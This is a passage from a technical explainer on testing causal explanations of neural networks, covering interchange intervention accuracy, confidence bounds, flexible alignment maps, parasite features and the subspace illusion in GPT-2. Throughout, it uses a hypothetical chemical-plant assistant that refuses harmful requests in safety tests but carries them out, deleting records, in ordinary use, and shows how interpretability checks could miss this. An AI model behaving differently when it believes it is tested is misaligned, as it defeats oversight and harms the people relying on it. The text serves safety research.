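A researcher can rarely compute the maximum, because there are too many interventions to try them all. Random testing is a poor way to look for a rare failure. If one pair of base and source inputs in a million fails, the probability that 10,000 random tests include a failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01.$$

In the other 99% of cases the researcher reports an IIA of 100%.

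A run without failures does put a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent tests all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 successes, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. To lower that bound to one in a million, the researcher needs about 3 million tests, all successful.

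These numbers apply when every test uses freshly drawn inputs, but researchers often save effort by reusing inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* takes 1,000 inputs and tests all million ordered pairs. If someone did this with the plant's assistant, the sample would have a 90% chance of missing the maintenance code, which appears in 1 input out of 10,000. Every test could then succeed, and the $3/n$ rule would seem to give a bound of 3 in a million, even though the true failure rate would be about 200 in a million if every pair involving the code fails. The number of different inputs matters more here than the number of pairs.

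The bound also holds only for the distribution the researcher sampled from. If all the inputs came from safety tests, even 3 million successes would not bound how often the explanation fails in ordinary use.

### Bounds that allow for early stopping

The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and may stop when the score looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) proposes bounds that remain valid even when they stop this way.

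The method first requires the researcher to state what the score is an average of. That means naming a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test, such as whether the outputs agree. The quantity to estimate is the true average $\theta$ over those distributions. After $n$ tests the method gives an interval $C_n$, and the intervals satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

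With $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true value. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid because it holds even if the researcher checks the interval after every test and stops for any reason.

The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent scores between 0 and 1. If the researcher commits to 10,000 tests, the estimate is within 0.014 of the true value with 95% confidence. Making the bound valid at every $n$ widens the margin to 0.034, because the method divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points.

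A second version is based on betting. For each possible value $m$ of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with \$1 and bets against $m$. If $m$ is the true value, the game is fair, and the chance of the gambler ever reaching \$20 is at most 5%. The method rules out $m$ if the gambler reaches \$20. Its intervals shrink faster when the scores vary little, as they usually do for an explanation that nearly always succeeds.

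Asiaee tested both versions on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The "explanations" were smaller networks that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, so they weren't human-readable algorithms. In each intervention, every retained unit had a fixed probability of being set to its value on another image. The table gives the estimated agreement for two of these probabilities, and the number of tests needed to certify at least 90% agreement at the lower probability.

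| How the units were reduced | Agreement, 10% swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped | Tests, Hoeffding | Tests, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep those that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units | 0.984 | 0.559 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keep a random half | 0.954 | 0.521 | 3,549 | 249 |

The same explanation can therefore agree with the network 99% or 69% of the time, depending on how many units each intervention swaps. Certifying 99% agreement for one number of swapped units does not rule out 69% agreement for another.

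Asiaee also certified circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Each test started from a corrupted prompt, replaced the circuit's activations with those from a clean prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average, and 357 tests were enough to certify recovery of at least 95%. Three of the heads recovered 96.4%, so the score barely distinguishes a small part of the circuit from the whole. The method also has to clip each result to between 0% and 100%, so prompts with recovery far above 100%, like those that Miller and colleagues found, count as perfect.

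The method allows researchers to focus tests where they expect failures, as long as some of the interventions come from the original distribution and the results are reweighted to match it. Targeting didn't reduce the number of tests needed, though. Certifying an agreement of at least 90% in a borderline case took a median of 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 when the sampler favoured units involved in past failures. Showing that another explanation's agreement was below 70% took medians of 88 and 118 tests, respectively.

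The certificate requires independent inputs, bounded scores and a claim chosen beforehand. Someone who tries 50 explanations and reports the best has to divide the allowed chance of error by 50, or use another correction. The method also still needs many tests to rule out rare failures. Asiaee limits each bet so that one success multiplies the gambler's money by at most $1 + m/2$, where $m$ is now a candidate failure rate. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes at least 62 tests, so the 64 in the table is almost the minimum. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 6 million tests with no failures, and a fixed-sample Hoeffding bound that narrow would take almost 2 trillion.

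Asiaee offers a way to estimate a score reliably, but treats establishing that the explanation has the right causal structure as a separate task and does not offer a way to do it. An IIA of 100% would be certified as easily for the rival that stores the pair of shapes as for the right algorithm.

### What an accuracy of 90% can mean

Even a precisely estimated IIA is hard to interpret when it isn't close to 100%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an explanation that succeeds on 70% of interventions is mostly right or could be completely misleading, and the same question applies at 90%.

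One possibility is that the failures are noise. The algorithm may be right, but the aligned subspace also contains some unrelated information that occasionally makes the network's output differ from the algorithm's. The failures would be spread across inputs with no obvious pattern, and the explanation would still be a good guide to what the network usually does.

The algorithm may instead be partly right. It might merge two things the network keeps separate into one variable, or describe a calculation that the network has only half finished at that layer. Failures would then follow a pattern, occurring on the combinations of values for which the missing distinction matters.

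Or the network may use a different algorithm on some inputs. Suppose a swap succeeds whenever the explanation is right about both the base and the source, and otherwise succeeds half the time by chance. If the explanation is right about a share $s$ of inputs, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = s^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s^2),$$

and an IIA of 90% means that $s$ is about 0.89. The network would be doing something else on more than a tenth of inputs. If those were the requests that the assistant took to be real, an explanation with an IIA of 90% would be wrong about all the cases that a safety researcher most wants to predict.

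The score alone can't distinguish these possibilities from one another or from the high baseline of an unbalanced sample. It can also be high for networks with random weights if the alignment map is flexible enough. To find out more, a researcher has to look at which interventions fail.

### Where an explanation holds

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* introduced a graph method for finding sets of inputs on which an explanation passes every test. Each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swapping states between them has the effect the explanation predicts in both directions. These sets are cliques, in which every input is joined to every other. The paper reports the size of the largest clique as a share of all inputs, and requires it to include at least one impactful pair. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of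 the same clique.

In May 2026, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, relaxed the condition and turned the idea into a recipe.

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for one variable of the proposed explanation, for instance with DAS.
3. Test swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs work in both directions. Put the remaining inputs in another group, or repeat the search on them.
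4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and examine what separates the groups.

They first applied this to GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate the formula $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is true half the time. They deliberately began with a crude explanation whose only variable was the final answer. At one early location, DAS aligned this variable with an IIA of about 78%. The recipe then split the inputs by whether $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was true. Swaps nearly always worked within each group but often failed between groups.

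We would expect this if the location held only $o_3$. When $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false, the answer is the same as $o_3$, so a state that carries $o_3$ looks like a state that carries the answer. When $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true, the answer is true whatever the state contains. If the two inputs come from different groups, the swap fails whenever the source's $o_3$ is false. This happens in $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.5 = 18.75\%$ of random pairs if the three $o$'s are independent, which would give an IIA of about 81%. The measured IIA of 78% therefore fell short of 100% mostly because the label was wrong, and very little because of noise. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on $o_1 \wedge o_2$ and recovered the whole formula. They could then distinguish it from $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which always gives the same answers.

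The second task was retrieval in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompt contained ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. According to the explanation, the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs worked in both directions. The explanation held when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last, and failed for the six in between. Using position to select new inputs from the good region gave an IIA of 90%. Using a classifier based on SAE features gave 98%, so position doesn't mark the boundary exactly.

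A high score inside a region can also be almost automatic. In the third task, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language people speak in a city. The alignment had an IIA of only 14.3% on new inputs, but using the recipe, they found a group of mainly English-speaking cities and a group of mainly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Replacing one English-speaking city's language with another's shouldn't change the answer, so neurons with no role in the task would pass most of these tests too. The 98% scores therefore add little to the useful result, which is the boundary between the groups. The researchers conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

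The first step of the recipe needs care in safety applications because it removes inputs that the network gets wrong, so that mistakes in the task don't count against the explanation. If declining is the correct response to a harmful request, this step would discard every case in which the plant's assistant deleted the records, and the remaining inputs would all fit the harm rule. Li and colleagues also note that the method starts from a task and an explanation already proposed, and that they tried it mainly on explanations with a single variable.

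### Combining explanations

Pîslar and colleagues combine explanations that hold in different regions into one model, which assigns each input to one of several algorithms and activates only that algorithm's variables. Inputs that fit none of the algorithms go to a trivial model, which is never wrong because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. They call the share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation the strength of the hypothesis. Requiring a higher IIA generally means leaving more inputs to the trivial model.

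They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to look for partial sums at each of its 12 layers. The network held the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only their total remained by layer 11. Between those layers, several explanations were partly right. Of the partial sums, the sum of the first two numbers fit best, probably because attention gives the network access to the first number when it processes the second, but not to the third. At layer 7, combinations of these explanations covered more inputs than any single one when the required IIA was 90% or higher.

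A second task, with logical formulas, had only 64 possible inputs. In the examples that Pîslar and colleagues describe, single explanations covered at most half of the inputs when the required IIA was 100%, while one combination of explanations covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, single explanations already covered every input, so combining them did not increase coverage.

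Some of this improvement may come from the procedure's extra freedom to assign inputs to algorithms according to which swaps succeeded, without giving a rule for the assignment. The classifier in Li and colleagues' recipe partly addresses this, since a region that exists only because of chance successes should be hard to predict on new inputs.

The procedure also measures IIA only between inputs assigned to the same algorithm. In the logic task of Li and colleagues, swaps within these groups worked, and the failures appeared between groups. Someone studying the plant's assistant could get perfect scores by assigning one algorithm, "decline harmful requests", to the tests and another, "carry them out", to ordinary use. The combination would describe the assistant's behaviour correctly, but only a swap between a test and a real request could show which internal state makes the assistant switch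 between them.

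## How flexible the map between network and algorithm may be

An IIA score depends on the alignment map as well as on the interventions. DAS searches for the best rotation of a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function, including ones that bend the activation space or cut it into pieces. A more flexible map can find variables that a network encodes in complicated ways. But it can also compute part of the algorithm itself, in which case a high score may reveal little about the network.

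*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly weak conditions every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which of those algorithms a network uses.

### Why an unrestricted map fits everything

The proof assumes five things:

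1. One could number the inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts made of tokens and of digital images.
2. Every layer keeps inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it, whether or not any input leads there.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
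5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights keep inputs distinct with probability one. The handcrafted network for comparing shapes does not, so the exact definition could rule out the rival that stored the first pair.

A layer with two neurons and numbered inputs illustrates how the proof works. Because the layer gives each input a different activation, a map can send each activation to a pair with the input's number in both coordinates, so that input 17 becomes $(17, 17)$ and input 40 becomes $(40, 40)$. If the algorithm's variable corresponds to the first coordinate, an interchange intervention with 17 as the base and 40 as the source gives $(40, 17)$, which no ordinary run produces.

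The researcher now has to turn $(40, 17)$ back into an activation, and nothing so far determines which one. Because the pair identifies both inputs, the map can compute the variable's value on input 40, combine it with input 17 as the algorithm prescribes, and return an activation that makes the network give the resulting answer. Such activations exist by the third assumption, and there are enough of them to give every pair its own, which keeps the map invertible. The map therefore carries out the intermediate steps of the algorithm, while the network only keeps the inputs apart and converts the final activation into an output.

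This would ruin the experiment proposed earlier for the chemical plant's assistant. Suppose the assistant follows the harm rule, and a researcher's sample contains harmful requests from tests and harmless requests from tests and ordinary use. The test rule gives the same responses as the harm rule on the whole sample. With an unrestricted map, copying the value "not a test" from an ordinary conversation into a harmful test can produce the deletion that the test rule predicts, because the map can use the identity of the two inputs to select an activation that causes it.

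### Experiments on untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest assigned whole neurons to each variable. Linear maps could first rotate or reflect the activations. Non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks, which the researchers could make more flexible by adding layers or making them wider.

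The first experiments used the hierarchical equality task and an MLP with three hidden layers. With linear maps, IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear maps, it stayed close to its maximum in all three layers, so the drop does not by itself show that the network had stopped using those variables by the third layer. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high IIA.

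For one algorithm, whose only variable holds the first object itself, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. The network retained this information, since all 1.28 million sampled inputs produced different activations. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on its training data, apparently because it lacked the capacity to memorise so many cases. The arrangement of the network's activations also made the map harder to learn. In the third layer, the closest activations from inputs with the same equality values were about 45 times closer together than the closest ones from inputs with different values. The limited capacity of real maps therefore still excludes some algorithms, but this depends as much on the map as on the network.

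The results for language models were more extreme. The researchers used the Pythia family of small open models and the task of identifying the indirect object. Their algorithm has one variable for the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is the first name or the second. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters.

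A random model cannot do the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but the construction in the proof suggests how the score can still be perfect. Whenever the base and source differ, the intervention can produce an activation that the model never reaches by itself, and the map determines what the model outputs from there. The model's wrong answers on ordinary inputs don't count against the score.

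The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, even before that point. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later, while the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them to believe that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they cannot justify the intuition formally. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, unrestricted maps find everything, and there is no theory of how much flexibility to allow in between.

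### A network trained to use one algorithm

Sutter and colleagues also tried a case where they knew the right answer. The input was three pairs of vectors, and the correct output was True if the middle pair matched and at least one outer pair did. An algorithm they call And-Or computes whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, then returns True if both are true. Another, And-Or-And, computes whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns True if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same output.

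The researchers trained one network to hold the variables of And-Or-And in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to hold those of And-Or. They then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 1.00 | 1.00 |
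| And-Or-And | And-Or | 0.75 | almost 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, and non-linear maps could not distinguish the two. This is good evidence that limiting the map helps. But the training procedure had put the variables in separate neurons, where a linear map was bound to find them, so linear maps may not work as well on a network that learned its own encoding.

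### Reasons for limiting the map

Philosophers had a similar dispute about brains and other physical systems. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, saying that a system implements a computation becomes trivial. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues respond by defining implementation relative to a class of admissible maps. They hold that the choice of class should depend on what people want from computational explanations, and they use generalisation and prediction to guide it.

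They illustrate the difficulty with a circuit for the equality task. It computes

$$D_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[x_1 = x_2] = [x_3 = x_4]\big],$$

and outputs $D_2$. Nothing in the circuit computes whether the last two shapes are equal, but an invertible map can recover that value as $Y_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$. With this map, the usual algorithm with variables $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ fits the circuit exactly. Simply copying $D_1$ from another input would not change the output, however. To imitate setting $Y_1$ to False, one has to set $D_1$ to False and also replace the rule for $D_2$ with one that returns True when the last two shapes differ. The replacement supplies a step that the circuit doesn't perform. Geiger and colleagues suggest that one might allow only operations that make sense as changes to what the system represents, which would probably exclude this one.

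Most researchers allow only linear maps, in line with the linear representation hypothesis. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. They encode each symbol by the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence by the vector's size, so a single direction can hold the same symbol at several positions.

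One can also test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main experiments on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, and the non-linear map scored 100% on the random model. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the non-linear map failed on the random model. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

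Random networks can serve as a baseline too. If a map reaches 100% on a network that has learned nothing, the same score on a trained network is no evidence of learning. This comparison would have shown that the non-linear maps' scores in the first experiment on names were not evidence of learning, without the need to test new names.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce convincing results for algorithms that a network doesn't use. Such a map needs only two directions in activation space, which it can link even if the network never does. One direction distinguishes two groups of inputs, and moving the activation along the other changes the output.

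Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $g$ and $n$. The first, $g$, is $-1$ after "the man" and $1$ after "the woman". The model writes "are" if $n$ is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so $n$ is $-1$ for both, and gender has no effect on the verb. Now suppose a linear map replaces these coordinates with $g$ and $n - g$. Swapping the first new coordinate while holding the second fixed changes $n$ along with $g$.

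The activation for "the man" becomes $(-1, 0)$ in the new coordinates. Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" gives $(1, 0)$, which converts back to $g = 1$ and $n = 1$, and the model outputs "are". The opposite swap gives $n = -3$, and the model outputs "is". Every swap between the two subjects therefore has the effect predicted by an absurd algorithm in which women take plural verbs.

In general, an interchange intervention on one coordinate of a linear map changes the base activation $h_b$ to

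$$h^{*} = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation, $r$ is the direction the map reads from and $w$ is the direction it writes to. In the example, the map reads only gender but writes to both gender and number. For a rotation, $r$ and $w$ have to be the same, which makes linking two features harder. A rotation halfway between $g$ and $n$ would raise $n$ by only 1, from $-1$ to 0, and leave it on the boundary. But if $g$ were $-3$ for men and 3 for women, the same rotation would raise $n$ to 2 and the model would write "are".

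*Parasite Features* gives conditions under which each kind of map can do this. Roughly, the two groups must be far enough apart that a swap between them changes the output, and each must be compact enough that a swap within it does not. Rotations need a wider separation because they cannot amplify a difference. For swaps within a group, the proof shows that the output stays the same. An unchanged output matches the algorithm only if the model already agreed with the algorithm on ordinary inputs, and the model did not agree with the rule about women and plural verbs.

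The researchers looked for the gender feature in real models, using either rotations or rotations followed by a stretch within two dimensions. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 8, and the best map with a stretch multiplied them by about 17. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12. Rotations alone may therefore be enough in some models.

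The same thing can happen with a more plausible algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and one hypothesis, from a published benchmark, is that it uses a variable for carrying a one. If so, copying the value "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search using only rotations could not find the variable, but a search using a rotation with a stretch found it at layer 20, and copying its value gave the predicted answers with high accuracy.

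To check this result, the researchers tested whether the same kind of map could link carrying to a change of some other amount. It could for every amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition changes a sum by 3 when there is a carry, so the success with 10 is not much evidence that the model carries. The researchers also removed the two dimensions that the map used. This lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. This test is weaker, since models can sometimes make up for a missing part. The researchers acknowledge that Llama may have a carry variable in some other form.

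### What the safeguards catch

Parasite features show that restricting maps to linear ones is not enough, and testing on new inputs doesn't always help either. In another experiment, the researchers linked the subject of a review to its sentiment, so that copying the state for an entertainment word or a food word changed whether Llama called the review positive or negative. The map worked on sentences with no nouns or adjectives from its training data, and made the predicted label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The false link generalises because the two directions it connects exist for new words as well as old ones.

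A random network would probably be a poor baseline here, although *Parasite Features* does not include that comparison. Training gives a model a direction that reliably controls verb number, so a parasite feature that uses this direction should score well above the same map on a random network. It seems more useful to test deliberately false algorithms on the trained network, as the researchers did with the amounts from 1 to 9. If the false algorithms score as well as the proposed one, the score is not evidence for the proposal.

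Geiger and colleagues' approach easily deals with the rule about gender, which predicts "the woman next to the counter are", a phrase the model wouldn't normally produce. It helps less with carrying, because an algorithm that carries gives the right answers to ordinary sums. An explanation based on carrying would have to predict something further, such as which sums the model gets wrong.

Deciding whether two features are unrelated also takes some judgement. *Parasite Features* gives two signs that are usually sufficient but not necessary. Either the concepts have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or moving along one direction does not affect the threshold on the other. For the plant's assistant, a linear map might link a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations with one that controls refusal. The swap would then support the test rule even if the assistant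 followed the harm rule. The researcher would have less reason to question this link than one between gender and verb number, because it would look like a discovery.

### Several explanations of one network

Even without parasite features, more than one explanation can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. Whether this matters depends on how the explanations differ.

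Some algorithms differ only in their labels. In the equality algorithm, each of the two variables could record whether a pair is equal or whether it is different. That gives four versions, with the last step adjusted where necessary. All four make the same predictions about every intervention, so counting them as separate explanations would exaggerate the problem.

Explanations can also disagree about where a mechanism is located. If the assistant has three attention heads and any one of them is enough to detect harm and cause a refusal, then $2^3 - 1 = 7$ different sets of heads preserve all its refusals. The choice among these sets doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the assistant will refuse, but it matters to someone who wants to monitor or edit the mechanism, because an explanation that names a single head wrongly implies that disabling it would stop the refusals.

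Explanations can also describe different steps that always lead to the same answer, as And-Or and And-Or-And do. The choice between them doesn't matter for predicting the outputs of an unaltered network, but it can matter after an intervention or further training, which might damage a variable that exists in only one of them.

So non-uniqueness does not undermine a prediction on which all the surviving explanations agree. But researchers usually know only that the explanations agree on the inputs studied, as the harm rule and the test rule do on safety tests. The theorem about unrestricted maps covers only algorithms that match the network's outputs on the chosen inputs, but it covers every such algorithm that fits within the network's layers. An interchange test with an unrestricted map therefore rules out little more than comparing outputs would.

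## Interventions that create internal states the network never reaches

Even with a restricted map, an interchange intervention can combine parts of two activations that no single input produces together. The network still computes an output from the combined state, but it may use weights that have no effect on its output for ordinary inputs. The result shows how the network behaves in a state it never normally enters, which may differ from how it computes its usual answers.

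### A swap that bypasses the pathway in use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a wrong explanation can pass an interchange test in this way. In a version of their example with the units renumbered, a network receives $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and computes

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = 0, \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_3.$$

The output always equals the input, which reaches it through $h_1$. The direction of $h_2$ is disconnected, because $h_2$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The direction of $h_3$ is dormant, because $h_3$ is the same for every input but would change the output if it varied.

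Suppose a researcher believes that the network stores $x$ along the direction $(0, 1, 1)$ and tests this by replacing the activation's component along that direction when $x = 1$ with its component when $x = -1$.

1. The base state is $(1, 1, 0)$ and the source state is $(-1, -1, 0)$.
2. Scaled to length 1, the direction is $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projection on $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ for the base and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for the source.
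3. The swap adds the difference, $-\sqrt{2}$, times $v$ to the base, which gives $(1, 1, 0) + (0, -1, -1) = (1, 0, -1)$.
4. The output is $1 + 2 \times (-1) = -1$, as the researcher predicted.

The opposite swap also works, so the explanation has an IIA of 100%, even though neither swap changed $h_1$. The difference between the two inputs came from $h_2$, and the effect on the output came from $h_3$. Swapping either one alone would have no effect, because $h_2$ is disconnected from the output and $h_3$ is dormant, with a value of zero on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction has the largest effect.

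MLPs have many disconnected dimensions available for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer don't affect its output.

### The subspace illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect object task, where GPT-2 small uses the order of the two names to find the right one. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the name movers through the residual stream, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in that MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. They tested both on sentences with new names and a new template.

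Their diagnostic splits a direction into the part that later weights read and the part they don't, then repeats the swap with each part. If the network uses the direction, swapping only the read part should work almost as well as swapping the whole direction. In the MLP, the read part is the part that the output matrix doesn't map to zero. In the residual stream, it is the part that the name movers use to compute their queries. In the table, a 100% drop means that the model scores the two names equally on average, and a larger drop means that it scores the wrong name higher.

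| What was swapped | MLP: drop in preference | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: drop in preference | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Read part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Unread part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, swapping one direction removed almost half of the preference, but swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without the part of it that the network doesn't read. The residual stream direction easily passed the same test. Swapping 100 dimensions in the MLP instead of one reduced the preference by 62%, but swapping the read and unread parts separately reduced it by only 17%.

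They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights in the same position and added the effect of each swap to the real MLP's output. These swaps reduced the preference more than the direction in the trained MLP had. The effect therefore seems to depend more on where the MLP is in the network than on what it has learned.

In a second experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, the researchers used 40 pairs of facts and trained a direction to make the model answer, for instance, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Swapping along that direction often succeeded in the MLPs they tried, but swapping only the read part, or the whole activation, had little effect.

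This helps explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights, can succeed even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on a single direction. When they removed that direction's unread part, the intervention raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact.

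### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion". They mainly argue that the diagnostic also rejects correct explanations. In the three-unit network, the output reads only $h_1 + 2h_3$, so the read part of any direction lies along $(1, 0, 2)$. For the true direction, $(1, 0, 0)$, the read part is $(0.2, 0, 0.4)$. Swapping just this part moves the output from 1 to 0.6, only a fifth of the way to $-1$.

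The same calculation for the false direction moves the output to 0.2, so the false direction does better on the diagnostic than the true one. The result also depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues note that the original code first stretches the read part to length 1, which they say makes the problem worse. In this network, stretching removes the problem, because both read parts become the same vector and both swaps give exactly $-1$. But the false direction then passes the diagnostic too. The diagnostic can be more informative about an MLP with 768 outputs, where different directions can have different read parts.

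Wu and colleagues also argue that a genuine representation will usually have an unread part, because the directions along which inputs make activations vary need not be orthogonal to the directions that later weights ignore. They consider the MLP result a fact about the geometry of the network's representations. The three-unit network can be described in rotated coordinates as computing $x - x + x$, which contains two equally good copies of the input. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation can make their false direction look like the true one, but argue that in a real model the rotation would have to mix parts as different as MLPs and the residual stream.

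The reply's other objections concern the experiments:

- The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything, and contrast it with IIAs of around 85% in their work on Alpaca.
- A large percentage drop in preference can be trivial. If the probabilities of two names go from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.5025 and 0.4975, the preference halves but the answer stays the same.
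- The experiment on facts trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it might not work for any other fact.
- Differences in how activations are distributed along the read and unread parts are correlations, so they can't show which part causes the output.

The objection about facts is strong, because DAS is normally trained on many examples and tested on separate ones. The objection about percentages is weaker here. GPT-2's average preference for the right name is equivalent to odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop in that preference would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also pointed out that circuits spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this much influence could flip the answer.

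When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The output of the layer's attention block reached 48%, though no single head scored above zero. The two groups therefore largely agree about where GPT-2 keeps the order of the names, but disagree about whether a direction that works by combining unread and dormant parts belongs to the mechanism. The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, in which case the swap would reveal one by disturbing the other. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, since nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. Their result with random weights supports their view of what GPT-2 learned, but doesn't count against the weaker claim that the direction can control the answer.

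### When an unnatural state is harmless

A test can be valid even if it creates a state the network never reaches. In the three-unit network, copying only $h_1$ from the run on $x = -1$ into the run on $x = 1$ gives $(-1, 1, 0)$, which no input produces either. The test is still valid because the leftover value in $h_2$ affects nothing.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between natural states always produces another natural state only if the set of natural states contains every combination of its coordinates' values. A disc of radius 1 centred at the origin doesn't, because swapping coordinates between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ can give $(1, 1)$, which lies outside it.

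Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. With all three, the modified activations were further from a sample of natural activations than other natural activations were. These are distances between whole distributions, so they don't show what fraction of individual interventions produce unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues also say conclusions drawn from these methods may still be correct.

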